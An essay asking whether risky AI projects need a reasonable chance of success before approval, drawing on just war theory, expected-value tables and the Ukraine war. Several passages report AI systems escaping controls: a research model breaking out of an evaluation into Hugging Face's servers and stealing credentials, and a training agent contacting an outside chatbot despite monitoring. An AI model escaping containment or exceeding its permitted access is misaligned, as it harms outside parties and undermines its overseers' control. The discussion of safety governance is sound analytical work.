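# Should a Risky AI Project Need a Reasonable Chance of Success Before It Is Approved?

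## The success condition and the AI decisions it might govern

A success condition is a requirement that a harmful or risky undertaking have a reasonable chance of achieving its goal. The best-known example comes from just war theory, the branch of ethics about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Many just war theorists think a state should not go to war if it will probably lose, even if it has a good reason to fight. A similar condition could apply to the most dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose developers must decide under great uncertainty whether to go ahead.

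Suppose a developer wants permission to train and then release a model that designs medicines. The model would have enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, so the project needs approval. The developer estimates an 80% chance of success. That estimate might be enough for approval by itself, or it might be one requirement among several. It might also mean little until the developer explains what would happen in the other 20% of cases.

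### The condition in just war theory

An overview of the field, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, gives six usual conditions for resorting to war:

- Just cause: the war is an attempt to stop the right kind of wrong, such as an invasion.
- Legitimate authority: whoever wages the war has the standing to do so.
- Right intention: that party is pursuing the just cause and not using it as an excuse.
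- Reasonable prospects of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its aims.
- Proportionality: the good that the war does outweighs the harm.
- Last resort, or necessity: no less harmful course would achieve the just cause.

According to McInerney's *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, theorists take "success" in this list to mean achieving the just cause, which modern theory limits to defending oneself or others. A state that drives out an invader has therefore succeeded even if it gains nothing else. Capturing a province does not make an intervention successful if it fails to stop the massacre it was meant to stop.

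The success condition is a fairly late addition to just war theory. Neither Augustine nor Thomas Aquinas, who gave the Christian theory its early form, included it. Political Theology Network's *The Ethics of a Just, Protracted War* traces it to two Spanish thinkers of the Renaissance, Francisco de Vitoria and Francisco Suárez, and links it to a worry that a just war could decay into a long and futile cycle of revenge. *Revising, or Rejecting, 'Reasonable Prospect of Success' in Just Wars?* (Neilsen, 2023) notes that it entered the modern list alongside last resort and proportionality. In their pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace*, the US Catholic bishops said its purpose was to prevent "irrational resort to force or hopeless resistance" when the result would be disproportionate or futile, but they also called it difficult to apply. Philosophers still dispute whether a poor chance of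 success can make a war wrong or only unwise.

### Training, internal use and release

A high-risk AI decision is a decision to train, use internally or release a system when one option carries a credible risk of catastrophe. These three decisions are separate, and the approver knows different things at each. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) similarly separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

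When deciding whether to approve training a model, the approver has to rely on forecasts based largely on earlier models, because the new one does not exist yet. These forecasts can fail abruptly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", that is, as developers build larger systems.

Events in 2026 suggested that training a model can be dangerous even when nobody outside the company can use it. In July, an OpenAI research model got past the company's controls during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discussed that incident alongside early evidence about Astra, a forthcoming model that the company thought might reach the "Critical" level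 of ability in cyberattacks. That level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which already treated development as a source of danger in its April 2025 version. The framework required safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, but for a model with "Critical" capability it required them during development, even if the company didn't plan to deploy the model.

OpenAI's main protection at the research stage is containment. The company does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that OpenAI trains its most capable models without an internet connection and monitors everything they produce. It also tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. On 20 September an agent in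 training nevertheless sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before the company stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

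Training can be approved more than once. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. An approver who reviews a run partway through can examine the partly trained model, which is much better evidence than a forecast. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It expects that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

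By the time the developer decides whether to allow internal use, it has an actual model to test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training, simulations of deployment and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and the company acknowledges that each method has limitations. The stakes also change, because employees start to use the model for real work outside the sealed research environment. There, 日本時事新聞 reports, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. A model that misbehaves at this point can affect the systems the company uses to build and run its other models.

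Internal use also produces evidence that earlier tests did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access. This is a good argument for small, reversible steps. It is also a reason to be cautious about any probability a developer states before such a step, because the estimate rests on tests like those that missed these failures.

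Release brings far more users, tasks and settings, and some of the users will try to cause harm. The approver can draw on the record of internal use and, for the most capable models, tests by outside parties. Some outcomes are fairly predictable by then. OpenAI's deployment simulation method estimates, before release, how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, but it cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would turn up about 100 times daily. This is tolerable for most faults, but a fault that could cause a catastrophe may matter even at rates well below what the method can detect.

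Release is not always the most dangerous of the three decisions. In its August report, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour more likely to come from using its models inside the company than from customers' use. Release does increase a separate danger, deliberate misuse by outsiders. But an approver who applied a success condition only at release would miss much of the risk.

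### Success, harmless failure and catastrophic failure

If a developer states an 80% chance of success, the remaining 20% could include at least two very different kinds of failure, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between them. In a harmless failure, the project misses its goal but only its own costs are lost. For example, the medicine model turns out to be mediocre, and the company has wasted its money. In a catastrophic failure, the project misses its goal and causes severe or irreversible harm to others, for example because someone uses the model to make a biological weapon.

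If the goal includes avoiding severe harm, the probabilities of success, harmless failure and catastrophic failure add up to 100%. (This simple scheme leaves out failures that cause moderate harm to others, which can happen in real projects.) The chance of catastrophe is at most 100% minus the chance of success, and it is lower if the project could also fail harmlessly. For the medicine model, the developer's figure of an 80% chance of success is compatible with a chance of catastrophe anywhere from zero to 20%.

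Expected value is the standard way to put such outcomes on one scale. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that success is worth 100 points compared with never starting the project, a harmless failure costs 10 points and a catastrophe costs 1,000. A project with an 80% chance of success, a 19% chance of harmless failure and a 1% chance of catastrophe then has this expected value:

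(0.80 × 100) − (0.19 × 10) − (0.01 × 1,000) = 80 − 1.9 − 10 = 68.1

The table sets that project, A, beside two others with the same values for each outcome. All the numbers are invented.

| Project | Success | Harmless failure | Catastrophic failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 19% | 1% | 68.1 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 15% | −70.5 |
| C | 30% | 70% | 0% | 23 |

Projects A and B have the same chance of success, but on these figures A is worth doing and B would be a disaster. Although Project C will probably fail, it is a better bet than B because its failure would hurt nobody else. A rule requiring at least a 50% chance of success would allow B and exclude C.

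The result also depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If it counts as a loss of 100,000 points instead of 1,000, the expected value of project A falls from 68.1 to about −922, although its chance of success is still 80%. The same kind of calculation gives the break-even probability, the chance of success at which expected benefits equal expected harms and costs.

Just war theorists use the same arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an option's expected harm as the probability-weighted average of the harms that might result, but notes that this simple definition hides some difficult issues.

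The probabilities also depend on how a technology is developed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, an approver is judging a particular plan, and the 80% estimate applies only to that plan. The same model with weaker safeguards would need a new estimate.

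### How far the comparison with war holds

War and dangerous AI projects can both do grave harm to people who never chose to take part. In both, someone has to decide before the outcome is known, and early estimates can be badly wrong. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, experts forecast that Kyiv would fall within the week, but a year later Ukraine was still fighting and regaining territory. Neilsen argues that these judgements tend to count material factors like weapons and money, and to neglect morale and the help that allies send once fighting has begun. The forecasts were wrong partly because of what happened after Ukraine decided to resist. An AI developer's forecast can go wrong in a similar way, since users and attackers will respond to a release in ways nobody has yet observed.

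The conditions for going to war also matter in deciding whether to continue one, so a government has to reassess them as the fighting goes on. Training runs and staged releases likewise give an approver chances to reassess an AI project, usually with much better information than a general has.

The comparison is weaker in another respect, because an AI project usually has no aggressor to resist. A state that declines to fight an invader may lose its independence, and Neilsen points out that surrender does not guarantee an end to the killing. Many people therefore find it reasonable to resist against poor odds, and the Catholic bishops allowed that defending key values "even against great odds" might sometimes be proportionate. If the approver turns down the medicine model, patients may wait longer for treatments. The approver should count that loss, but it is different from conquest. Some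 developers reply that a reckless rival is equivalent to an aggressor, an argument that needs separate examination.

Traditional just war theorists hold that only states have the right to wage war, whereas private companies have largely decided for themselves whether to go ahead with risky AI projects. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group at OpenAI recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy on catastrophic risk "a voluntary framework". Neilsen defends Ukraine's resistance partly on the ground that Ukrainians wanted to fight and stood to gain from it. A company that risks other people's lives cannot easily claim that kind of consent.

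The harm from AI may also spread much further than the harm from war. Wars do affect people far from the fighting. Political Theology Network, for example, cites an estimate in *The Economist* that Ukraine's food exports provided the calories for 400 million people, mostly in Africa and Asia. But most wars leave most of the world intact, while the worst outcomes people fear from AI could affect everyone, including those who would have shared little in the benefits.

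Perhaps the most important difference between wars and AI projects, for a success condition, is the harm that failure usually does. A lost war has almost always killed people, so a low chance of victory means that many may die for nothing. AI projects often fail in ways that cost only money, so a low chance of success may be no objection to them. But if failure would be catastrophic, even a high chance of success offers little reassurance.

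## Deciding whether the requirement is prudence or a moral constraint

An approver who rejects a project because it will probably fail might think it is a bad bet, or that going ahead would wrong somebody. If it is only a bad bet, a developer who bears the whole loss can reasonably ask to be left alone, and a valuable enough goal can make up for poor odds. If going ahead would wrong other people, the developer's willingness to take the risk is irrelevant. Just war theorists disagree about which objection underlies the requirement of a reasonable chance of success, and some reject the requirement entirely.

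### Two meanings of "prudential"

Theorists often call the success condition "prudential", but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

In ordinary English, prudence means looking after one's own interests, and Eckert uses the word this way in *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*. She calls a hopeless war imprudent because it invites harm on the state that starts it, and unjust because it inflicts harm on the people of another state. She therefore treats the success condition as a moral principle, though applying it takes strategic judgement. Childress, in *Just-War Theories* (1978), also grants that a hopeless war is imprudent, but he finds "more than a dictate of prudence" in the condition because war means injuring and killing people. Bryan McGraw (2024) also uses prudence in this narrow sense when he argues that some questions about success go beyond it.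 He takes success to mean winning "in the right way for the right end".

An older meaning of prudence is practical wisdom, or skill in judging what to do in a particular case. Someone who is prudent in this sense considers other people's interests as well as their own. An essay on Ukraine in the online journal Public Discourse uses this meaning. Its author argues that nobody can calculate the outcome of a war, so the success condition depends heavily on the "prudential judgment" of the leader in charge. The essay also calls a hopeless defence imprudent on the moral ground that leaders should never waste their soldiers' lives.

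Calling the condition prudential therefore does not settle whether it is wrong to break it. It is clearer to contrast prudential considerations with moral constraints. A wise decision-maker weighs a prudential consideration, but going against it does not by itself make an act wrong. Breaking a moral constraint is wrong even if doing so would bring somewhat better results.

The requirement could also fall between prudence and a moral constraint. Childress borrows from the philosopher W. D. Ross the idea of a prima facie duty, which always has moral force but can be overridden by a stronger duty. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a more urgent duty may have acted rightly, but still owes the other person an explanation and perhaps some effort to make up for it. Childress thinks that states have a prima facie duty not to injure or kill, and that the conditions for a just war set out what a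 state must show before it overrides that duty. He also raises the possibility that the conditions are themselves prima facie duties. A state could then be right to fight despite poor odds, but the odds would still count morally against fighting and would leave the state with obligations.

### A consideration that a strong cause can override

In Neilsen's account, traditionalists treat just war theory more as guidance for statecraft than as a checklist. They want leaders to consider the chance of success, but they allow a strong enough cause to override it. The clearest example is what Michael Walzer calls a supreme emergency, when a whole political community's survival is at stake. Such a community may fight even if it will probably be defeated, because it could lose everything by not fighting. Brian Orend, another traditionalist, still thinks the victims should consider their chances, and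 he describes this as something they owe themselves.

The traditionalist view avoids an ugly implication of a strict success condition. Lang (2024) points out in *Against the Odds* that such a condition seems to make resistance less acceptable the more powerful the aggressor is. It might even encourage aggressors to build up their strength until resisting them became wrong as well as unwise. Lang thinks this worry can be answered, but traditionalists don't need an answer because they never treat poor odds alone as decisive.

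Neilsen objects that there is no point in including the condition if a just cause is enough to set it aside. This goes too far, because a consideration that is outweighed by national survival need not be outweighed by a lesser aim. If a distant civil war posed no threat to a government's own people, for example, the government could decide against sending troops because they would have little chance of ending the killing.

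The more serious problem is vagueness. Childress describes an approach in which a war has to meet the conditions "more or less", but no single condition is essential. He thinks this is probably closest to how citizens and policy-makers reason, but notes that it doesn't specify how closely a war must meet the conditions. Traditionalists face the same difficulty, because they can tell a leader to weigh the odds against the cause, but not how bad the odds must be before a given cause is too weak to justify war.

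### A requirement to protect other people

Revisionists apply to war the moral standards that govern individuals. Helen Frowe, one of the best-known revisionists, argues on this basis that the success condition is a moral requirement. As Neilsen reports her argument, it is wrong for a person to use force in self-defence if it would probably fail and would expose bystanders to significant harm. A war of self-defence that a state will probably lose likewise exposes many people to death and injury, so the state should not fight it, even though it is the victim.

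In Frowe's example, the victim's fighting back is wrong because it is likely to fail and also endangers bystanders. Without the bystanders, the example shows nothing about whether the victim may fight. Her argument supports requiring a reasonable chance of success for acts that endanger people who are not responsible for the threat, as war almost always does.

Neilsen replies that the civilians of an invaded country aren't bystanders, because the army fights on their behalf, they stand to gain from its efforts, and many of them may want it to fight. This weakens the comparison with a stranger caught in the crossfire but doesn't defeat it, because some civilians will oppose the war and young children cannot consent to it. People in neighbouring countries may also suffer without having had any say.

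Lang defends the condition on the grounds that a government orders other people to risk their lives, whereas a person who stands up to an attacker risks his own. He argues that soldiers accept danger as part of their role, but that their lives matter as much as anyone else's and a government should not sacrifice them for no discernible gain. He adds that soldiers facing impossible odds may be unable to shield civilians, and that an aggressor may not respect the rules that protect civilians.

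Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, accepts that war requires a reasonable prospect of success but holds that a person may defend herself even when her prospects are low. In her view, the requirement for war rests on the nature of political authority and responsibility, which have no counterpart in personal self-defence. She thinks many contemporary theorists miss this because they treat war as self-defence on a larger scale.

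Frowe and Uniacke could agree about a particular war and still disagree about what else the success condition applies to. If the condition protects bystanders, it should apply to anyone who endangers them, including a company. If it comes from political authority, it applies most naturally to governments, so it would bind a government that licenses a dangerous project but might not bind the company asking for the licence in the same way.

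### Resistance that cannot succeed

Daniel Statman has raised the hardest cases for a success condition on self-defence. In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the Treblinka death camp, knowing that they would almost certainly die. Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, quotes Statman's point that a success condition would imply the fighters had no right to kill Germans in self-defence, because they could not save their own lives. Statman finds this shocking, as most people would. Frowe gives a smaller case with the same structure, in which a woman cannot stop a rapist but breaks his wrist while resisting him, and hardly anyone thinks she has wronged him.

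Statman's solution is to reconsider the victims' aim. The ghetto fighters wanted to reaffirm their honour by refusing to be treated as objects that an aggressor could use or discard. Determined resistance achieves that aim even when it saves no lives, so the fighters' resistance met the success condition.

This rescues the condition but faces serious objections. Statman holds that acts of this kind *necessarily* succeed in protecting honour, so any victim who fights back with enough courage will pass the test. Joseph Bowen has criticised the solution as too permissive. Hereth poses a dilemma. If victims keep their honour whether or not they resist, violence was not needed to protect it, and the resistance violates the separate requirement of necessity. But if victims lose their honour by not resisting, the theory is insulting to everyone who was too frightened or too weak to fight. Hereth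 finds that conclusion morally repugnant and rejects the solution, without suggesting that the victims who did fight back were wrong.

Other philosophers accept hopeless resistance more directly. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, defends the intuition that an innocent victim may use futile force against a wrongful attacker. He also quotes Uniacke's qualification that people can justify force as self-defence only if they believe it could fend off the threat at least "to some extent". So a slim hope is enough on Uniacke's view, but someone with no hope needs some other justification.

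These cases are so persuasive because the victim harms only the attacker. Suppose the woman could break her attacker's wrist only by doing something that would probably kill a child in the next room. It would then matter a great deal whether her resistance had any chance of stopping the attack. Statman's cases are strong evidence against a success condition that covers every use of force, but much weaker evidence against one that applies only when innocent people are in danger.

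### Hurka's reduction to proportionality

Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), agrees that fighting a hopeless war is wrong, but he thinks the proportionality condition already forbids it.

He first considers the benefits of a war, and counts only some of them. Resisting aggression or preventing genocide can justify war by itself. Disarming the aggressor and deterring future attacks cannot justify starting a war, but they can strengthen the case once a state has a just cause. Some further benefits count if they result from achieving the just cause. But entertaining bored soldiers or lifting the economy out of recession doesn't help to justify a war.

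Hurka is much less selective about harms. Damage to the economy counts against a war, even though a wartime boom doesn't count in its favour. He also gives more weight to the harms a war directly causes than to the benefits it produces.

Hurka then compares the war with what would happen without it. In his example, a war that will kill 10,000 civilians but remove a dictator who would have killed 100,000 saves 90,000 lives on balance. For the comparison he uses the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. If he used what the state would actually have done, a state that would have spent the money on helping its poor would find it harder to justify the same war than one that would have spent it on tax cuts for the rich.

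Hurka's example assumes that the war succeeds. But suppose it kills 10,000 civilians whether or not it succeeds, and that if it fails, the dictator will kill his 100,000. With a 50% chance of success, the war would save an expected 50,000 people, five times as many as it killed. At 10%, the two numbers would be equal. At 5%, the state would be killing 10,000 people to save an expected 5,000, which is clearly disproportionate. If deaths that the state causes count double, the war is disproportionate at any chance of success below 20%.

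The same reasoning can be written as a formula. A war is proportionate only if

p × B > w × H

where p is the chance of success, B is the value of the relevant benefits if the war succeeds, H is the expected harm, and w is the extra weight given to harm that the state causes. As p gets close to zero, so does the left side, and any serious harm becomes excessive. That is Hurka's reduction: a war with little or no chance of success always fails the proportionality test, so theorists don't need a separate condition to rule it out.

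Francisco Suárez gave an early defense of a success condition based on proportionality. He proposed that a sovereign should be "morally certain of victory" before going to war. Public Discourse quotes his explanation that, without this certainty, the sovereign risked inflicting losses on his state "greater than the advantages involved".

Hurka keeps necessity separate from proportionality because a war can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the war against the dictator has a 90% chance of success. It would save an expected 90,000 people and kill 10,000, for a net gain of 80,000 lives. If sanctions would kill nobody and had an 85% chance of removing him, their net gain would be 85,000, so the war would be proportionate but unnecessary. The chance of success therefore matters twice, once when the state weighs the war by itself and again when it compares the war with the alternatives.

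### What the reduction leaves out

Hurka's argument applies to wars with almost no chance of success, but it cannot justify a fixed minimum chance. Imagine a war that would kill 10,000 people and has a 5% chance of saving two million. It would save an expected 100,000, so it is proportionate even if the deaths it causes count double. A rule requiring at least a 10% chance of success would forbid it. Supporters of such a rule can't object that the killing would be pointless, because the war does far more good than harm in expectation, so they need another argument. They might distrust leaders who justify dangerous plans by pointing to a small chance of an enormous benefit, or think that moral rules should limit the risks one person imposes on another.

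The reduction also risks giving too little weight to soldiers' deaths. McMahan writes in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* that traditional just war theory places no proportionality limit on harm to enemy combatants. Hurka notes that their deaths usually count for much less than those of civilians, and that the same is true to some extent of a state's own soldiers. A hopeless battle fought far from any town might then look proportionate, or at least less disproportionate than it should, even though it would be exactly the kind of waste that worries Lang.

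McMahan deals with this by treating ineffective harm as a violation of the necessity condition. To distinguish necessity from proportionality, he describes an attacker who is about to kill 1,000 people. The defenders can stop him with a weapon that causes a temporary injury or with one that leaves him in pain for life. Using the crueller weapon would be proportionate, given the lives at stake, but unnecessary, because the milder one works just as well. Harm that achieves nothing is also unnecessary, because the state could get the same result by doing nothing. On this view, the chance of success still matters, but it is one of several factors in deciding which means is morally best.

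Even if proportionality and necessity together rule out every futile war, a separate success condition may still be useful as a question. In a later article, Uniacke argues that conditions meant to guide action should not merge morally distinct elements. A leader told only that a war is "disproportionate" can't tell whether the plan is unlikely to work or would do too much harm even if it did. The leader needs a better strategy in the first case and may need to abandon the plan in the second.

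Canadian constitutional law treats the questions separately when a law infringes rights. McMahan, who credits the example to Hurka, explains that such a law must have a pressing objective, be rationally connected to that objective, impair rights as little as possible, and have harms that don't exceed its benefits. The rational connection corresponds to hope of success. Lawyers group the last three requirements as the "proportionality" test, but a law must meet each one. It seems sensible to treat a project's chance of success the same way. Hurka's argument removes most of the case for an independent moral rule, but an approver should still ask directly whether the plan is likely to work.

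### The case for dropping the condition

Neilsen goes further, suggesting that just war theory may be better off without a success condition, whether as a requirement or as a consideration. She complains that forecasts neglect morale and allied support. She also worries that states that need military strength to show they could win may be tempted to acquire more powerful weapons, perhaps even nuclear ones, and that a quick surrender may encourage the aggressor to invade another country. She does accept that some fighting is senseless slaughter, such as the Battle of the Nek at Gallipoli in the First World War, where commanders sent wave after wave of Australian troops forward to be killed. She proposes moving the success condition to the rules for conduct within war, where it could prevent such attacks without requiring an invaded country to surrender.

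A 2024 issue of *The Review of Faith & International Affairs* took up the same question. One contribution, *Likelihood of Success, the Science of War, and the False Security*, argues for abandoning the condition, partly because so little is known about what determines the outcome and length of wars. A test that sounds scientific may give leaders false confidence in what is a matter of judgement. The article also repeats the common complaint that the condition favours powerful states and makes defensive wars look illegitimate. McGraw objects that the condition adds little for leaders who already think rationally and morally about war, and would replace "Likelihood of Success" with "Likely Consequences".

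McGraw's replacement still depends on probability, because nobody can estimate the likely consequences of a war without some idea of whether it will succeed. The proportionality test needs that estimate too. If people know too little about war to judge its chances, they also know too little to judge its expected benefits, so the argument from ignorance threatens much more than the success condition. The argument is more convincing against numerical thresholds, because a leader may be able to tell a desperate plan from a promising one without being able to tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance.

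### Ukraine in February 2022

The Russian invasion of Ukraine is now the standard test case. Russia had more troops, more firepower and more advanced weapons, and it opened with an airborne assault on an airport just outside Kyiv. Analysts expected a quick Russian victory, and US officials offered to evacuate President Volodymyr Zelensky, but he stayed. According to the essay in Public Discourse, Zelensky and his commanders judged the odds for themselves and thought Ukraine could blunt the attack.

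They were right about that, although the losses were terrible. By March 2023, according to figures Neilsen collected, the war had caused 18,000 Ukrainian civilian casualties and killed up to 13,000 Ukrainian soldiers. The United States estimated that 200,000 Russian soldiers were dead or wounded. Later that year Ukraine was slowly retaking territory, but Russia still held Crimea and parts of the east. In 2024 Lang described Ukraine as still under attack. Ukraine had succeeded if success meant surviving as an independent state, but not if it meant recovering all its territory.

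The forecast that Kyiv would fall within days was wrong, but this does not by itself refute the success condition. Suppose a bank lends only to people who will probably repay, and it turns away a good customer because it misread her income. The bank misapplied its rule, but the rule could still be sensible. If the odds really had been poor and Ukraine had been lucky, that would not refute the condition either, since an event with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Childress makes the related point that later critics should judge leaders by what they could and should have foreseen.

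It would be more damaging if forecasters kept making the same kind of mistake. If they regularly underestimate countries that defend themselves, a rule based on their forecasts will regularly require such countries to give up. Better forecasting might solve this, but one war isn't enough evidence to show whether it can. If it can't, the rule might be right in theory but harmful in practice, which is the strongest case for dropping it.

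A forecast may also fail because the decision to fight changes the odds. Zelensky's refusal to leave helped to bring in foreign weapons and money that Ukraine did not have when Russia invaded. Eckert describes an even more abrupt change in Sierra Leone. In 1995 rebels had come within twenty kilometres of the capital, Freetown, and the government was close to defeat. It then hired a private military company, Executive Outcomes, which helped it recover the area around the capital and the mineral-rich areas. In November 1996 the rebels signed a peace agreement that required the company to leave, and by the following May the government had fallen. An estimate of the government's chances that left out the contract would have been badly wrong. Leaders should ask how likely a particular plan is to work, given the help it will probably attract.

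We can test the moral rule separately from the forecasters' accuracy by supposing that Ukraine really had only a 5% chance of remaining independent. Would it have been wrong to fight?

Traditionalists would say that poor odds did not rule out resistance by Ukraine, because its survival was at stake. They would still expect its leaders to think hard about the harm resistance would cause.

Neilsen believes that revisionists would have had to condemn the decision, but that depends on how high a chance of success they require. Lang takes a "reasonable" prospect to mean one that is not very low, while Eckert asks only for some realistic possibility of prevailing. A 5% chance would probably not meet Lang's standard but might meet Eckert's. Frowe's argument depends on the danger to bystanders, so a revisionist would also have to decide how many of the people at risk were bystanders rather than willing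 participants. Lang sees no objection in principle to Ukraine's resistance, though he insists that leaders must take the casualties into account.

On Hurka's approach, a 5% chance of independence would not by itself decide whether Ukraine should fight, because independence was not the only relevant benefit. Fighting would also weaken Russia's army and might deter later invasions, even if Ukraine lost. Hurka gives deterrence a similar role in the Falklands War of 1982. He suggests that Britain's claim to a few remote, thinly populated islands may not have justified the harm of a war, but that the claim and the deterrence of aggression elsewhere may have justified it together. Neilsen wants to count a weakened Russia and a stronger NATO as kinds of success. Hurka's method can count a weakened Russia as a benefit without calling it success. It might exclude some of the gains to NATO, because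 he doubts that benefits count when they come from the means of fighting rather than from achieving the just cause. He makes this point about the Gulf War of 1991, in which the coalition that the United States had assembled helped the Israeli–Palestinian peace process.

Those who would drop the success condition can conclude that Ukraine was permitted to fight without estimating its chances. Neilsen gives most weight to the fact that Ukrainians wanted to fight. But unless her proposal also drops proportionality, someone still has to judge whether the likely gains were worth so many deaths, and that depends partly on the chance of success.

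### Two AI projects

To apply the four positions to AI, suppose that early tests of the medicine model go badly, and the developer lowers its estimated chance of success from 80% to 20%. There is a 79% chance of harmless failure and a 1% chance that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe. A second developer wants to build a system that schedules repairs in its own factories. This system also has a 20% chance of success, but if it fails, its backers lose their money and nobody else suffers.

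The positions agree that the developer may go ahead with the repair system. Frowe's argument doesn't apply because no bystanders are in danger. McMahan would say that the backers' consent justifies the losses they risk, and that a loss within the limits they accepted does not wrong them. This remains true if the odds get worse. Suppose success would gain the backers 100 points and failure would lose them 10. The project's expected value is 12 points at a 20% chance of success but −4.5 at 5%, which would make it a bad bet. An adviser should tell them so as a matter of prudence in the narrow, self-interested sense, but an approver has no moral reason to stop them.

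The medicine model endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and here the positions diverge.

| Position | What it implies for the medicine model at 20% |
|---|---|
| Traditionalist | Poor odds count against approval, but a strong enough cause could override them |
| Revisionist | Approval is wrong if 20% is not a reasonable chance, because outsiders are in serious danger |
| Hurka's reduction | Approval depends on whether the expected benefits justify the expected harm |
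| No success condition | Poor odds are no separate objection, but the project must still be proportionate and necessary |

A traditionalist approver has the most discretion. New treatments are a serious cause, but less serious than a nation's survival, so it is hard to see why they should override poor odds as easily as self-defence does. The approver could still decide that they do. Either way, the developer and the people exposed to the danger would have little basis for challenging the decision.

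The revisionist position gives those people more protection, but it needs a minimum chance of success, and Frowe's example does not supply a number. A minimum would also not be enough by itself, because a project like B in the earlier table could meet it despite having a 15% chance of catastrophe. Revisionists who also apply proportionality can reject such a project.

Hurka's method requires the approver to put values on the outcomes. With the same values as in the earlier table, the medicine model's expected value at 20% is

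(0.20 × 100) − (0.79 × 10) − (0.01 × 1,000) = 20 − 7.9 − 10 = 2.1

This total is barely positive, and it falls to −7.9 if harm to outsiders counts double, so the project would then fail. Some extra weight for that harm seems right. McMahan says that when innocent people would suffer the harm, the harm prevented must be substantially greater, and he sets an even stricter standard when the people who benefit are not the people who suffer. But the catastrophe would result from someone else's crime, and Hurka thinks other people's choices can affect how much a harm counts. An approver would have to decide how far a developer can rely on that excuse when it knew its model could help someone commit such a crime.

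If the comparison with war holds, saving patients' lives counts in favour of the medicine model, but the developer's profits do not, just as an economic boom cannot justify a war. An approver who counted the profits might accept a project that the treatments alone could not justify.

Dropping the success condition would make little difference if the approver kept proportionality and necessity, but it would be reckless if the approver also stopped considering whether the project was likely to succeed. Neilsen's main reasons for letting Ukraine fight were that its people faced an aggressor and wanted to resist. Neither reason applies to a developer whose model endangers strangers for a one-in-five chance of a useful drug.

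Of the four, Hurka's approach is the best basis for approving such a project, with Uniacke's correction that the approver should examine the chance of success as a separate step. It explains why poor odds matter when outsiders are in danger but not when willing backers bear the whole loss. It also means that a success threshold for AI would need its own justification. However, the people whose money is at risk may not have agreed to the risk. If a pension fund paid for the repair system, the savers may have had no more say than the soldiers in Lang's argument, and the fund managers' own willingness to gamble would not be enough to justify the risk to them.

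## Stating what the project must succeed at

A developer who gives a project an 80% chance of success must say what would count as success. Just war theorists define success in war by the just cause for fighting it. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and the same training run can have a 90% or a 45% chance of success depending on the goal. If the approver lets the developer set the goal, the developer can in effect choose the project's estimated chance of success.

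### Four goals for one training run

Suppose the developer of the medicine model wants to train a more capable successor and has two plans. Under the fast plan, it trains on all the biology it can find and adds safeguards at the end. Under the careful plan, it removes the most dangerous material first and pauses several times for tests, so the model is more likely to fall short. The developer could state any of four goals:

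- Capability: the model designs drug molecules better than expert chemists do on an agreed test.
- Safe capability: the model passes that test and causes nobody severe harm.
- Return: the developer earns back the cost of the run.
- Benefit: the world is better off than if the run had not happened.

The table gives invented chances of success for each plan.

| Goal | Fast plan | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|
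| Capability | 90% | 70% |
| Safe capability | 60% | 68% |
| Return | 65% | 50% |
| Benefit | 45% | 51% |

The fast plan has a 90% chance of producing a model that passes the test, but a third of those cases end in severe harm, so the chance of a safe success is 60%. Severe harm lowers the careful plan's chance by only two percentage points. The benefit figures are based on the assumption that in a quarter of safe successes, patients would have received equally good medicines from someone else.

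The approver can reach opposite decisions about the same two plans, depending on the goal and the success threshold. An 80% threshold for capability requires accepting the fast plan and rejecting the careful one, while a 50% threshold for benefit requires the reverse.

Capability is the worst of the four goals for this purpose, because the knowledge that makes the model useful also makes it dangerous, and most precautions take time or reduce performance. The most dangerous project may therefore pass most easily. For example, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an evaluation of hacking ability, and it was a success if judged only as a demonstration of skill. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. They ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private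 code.

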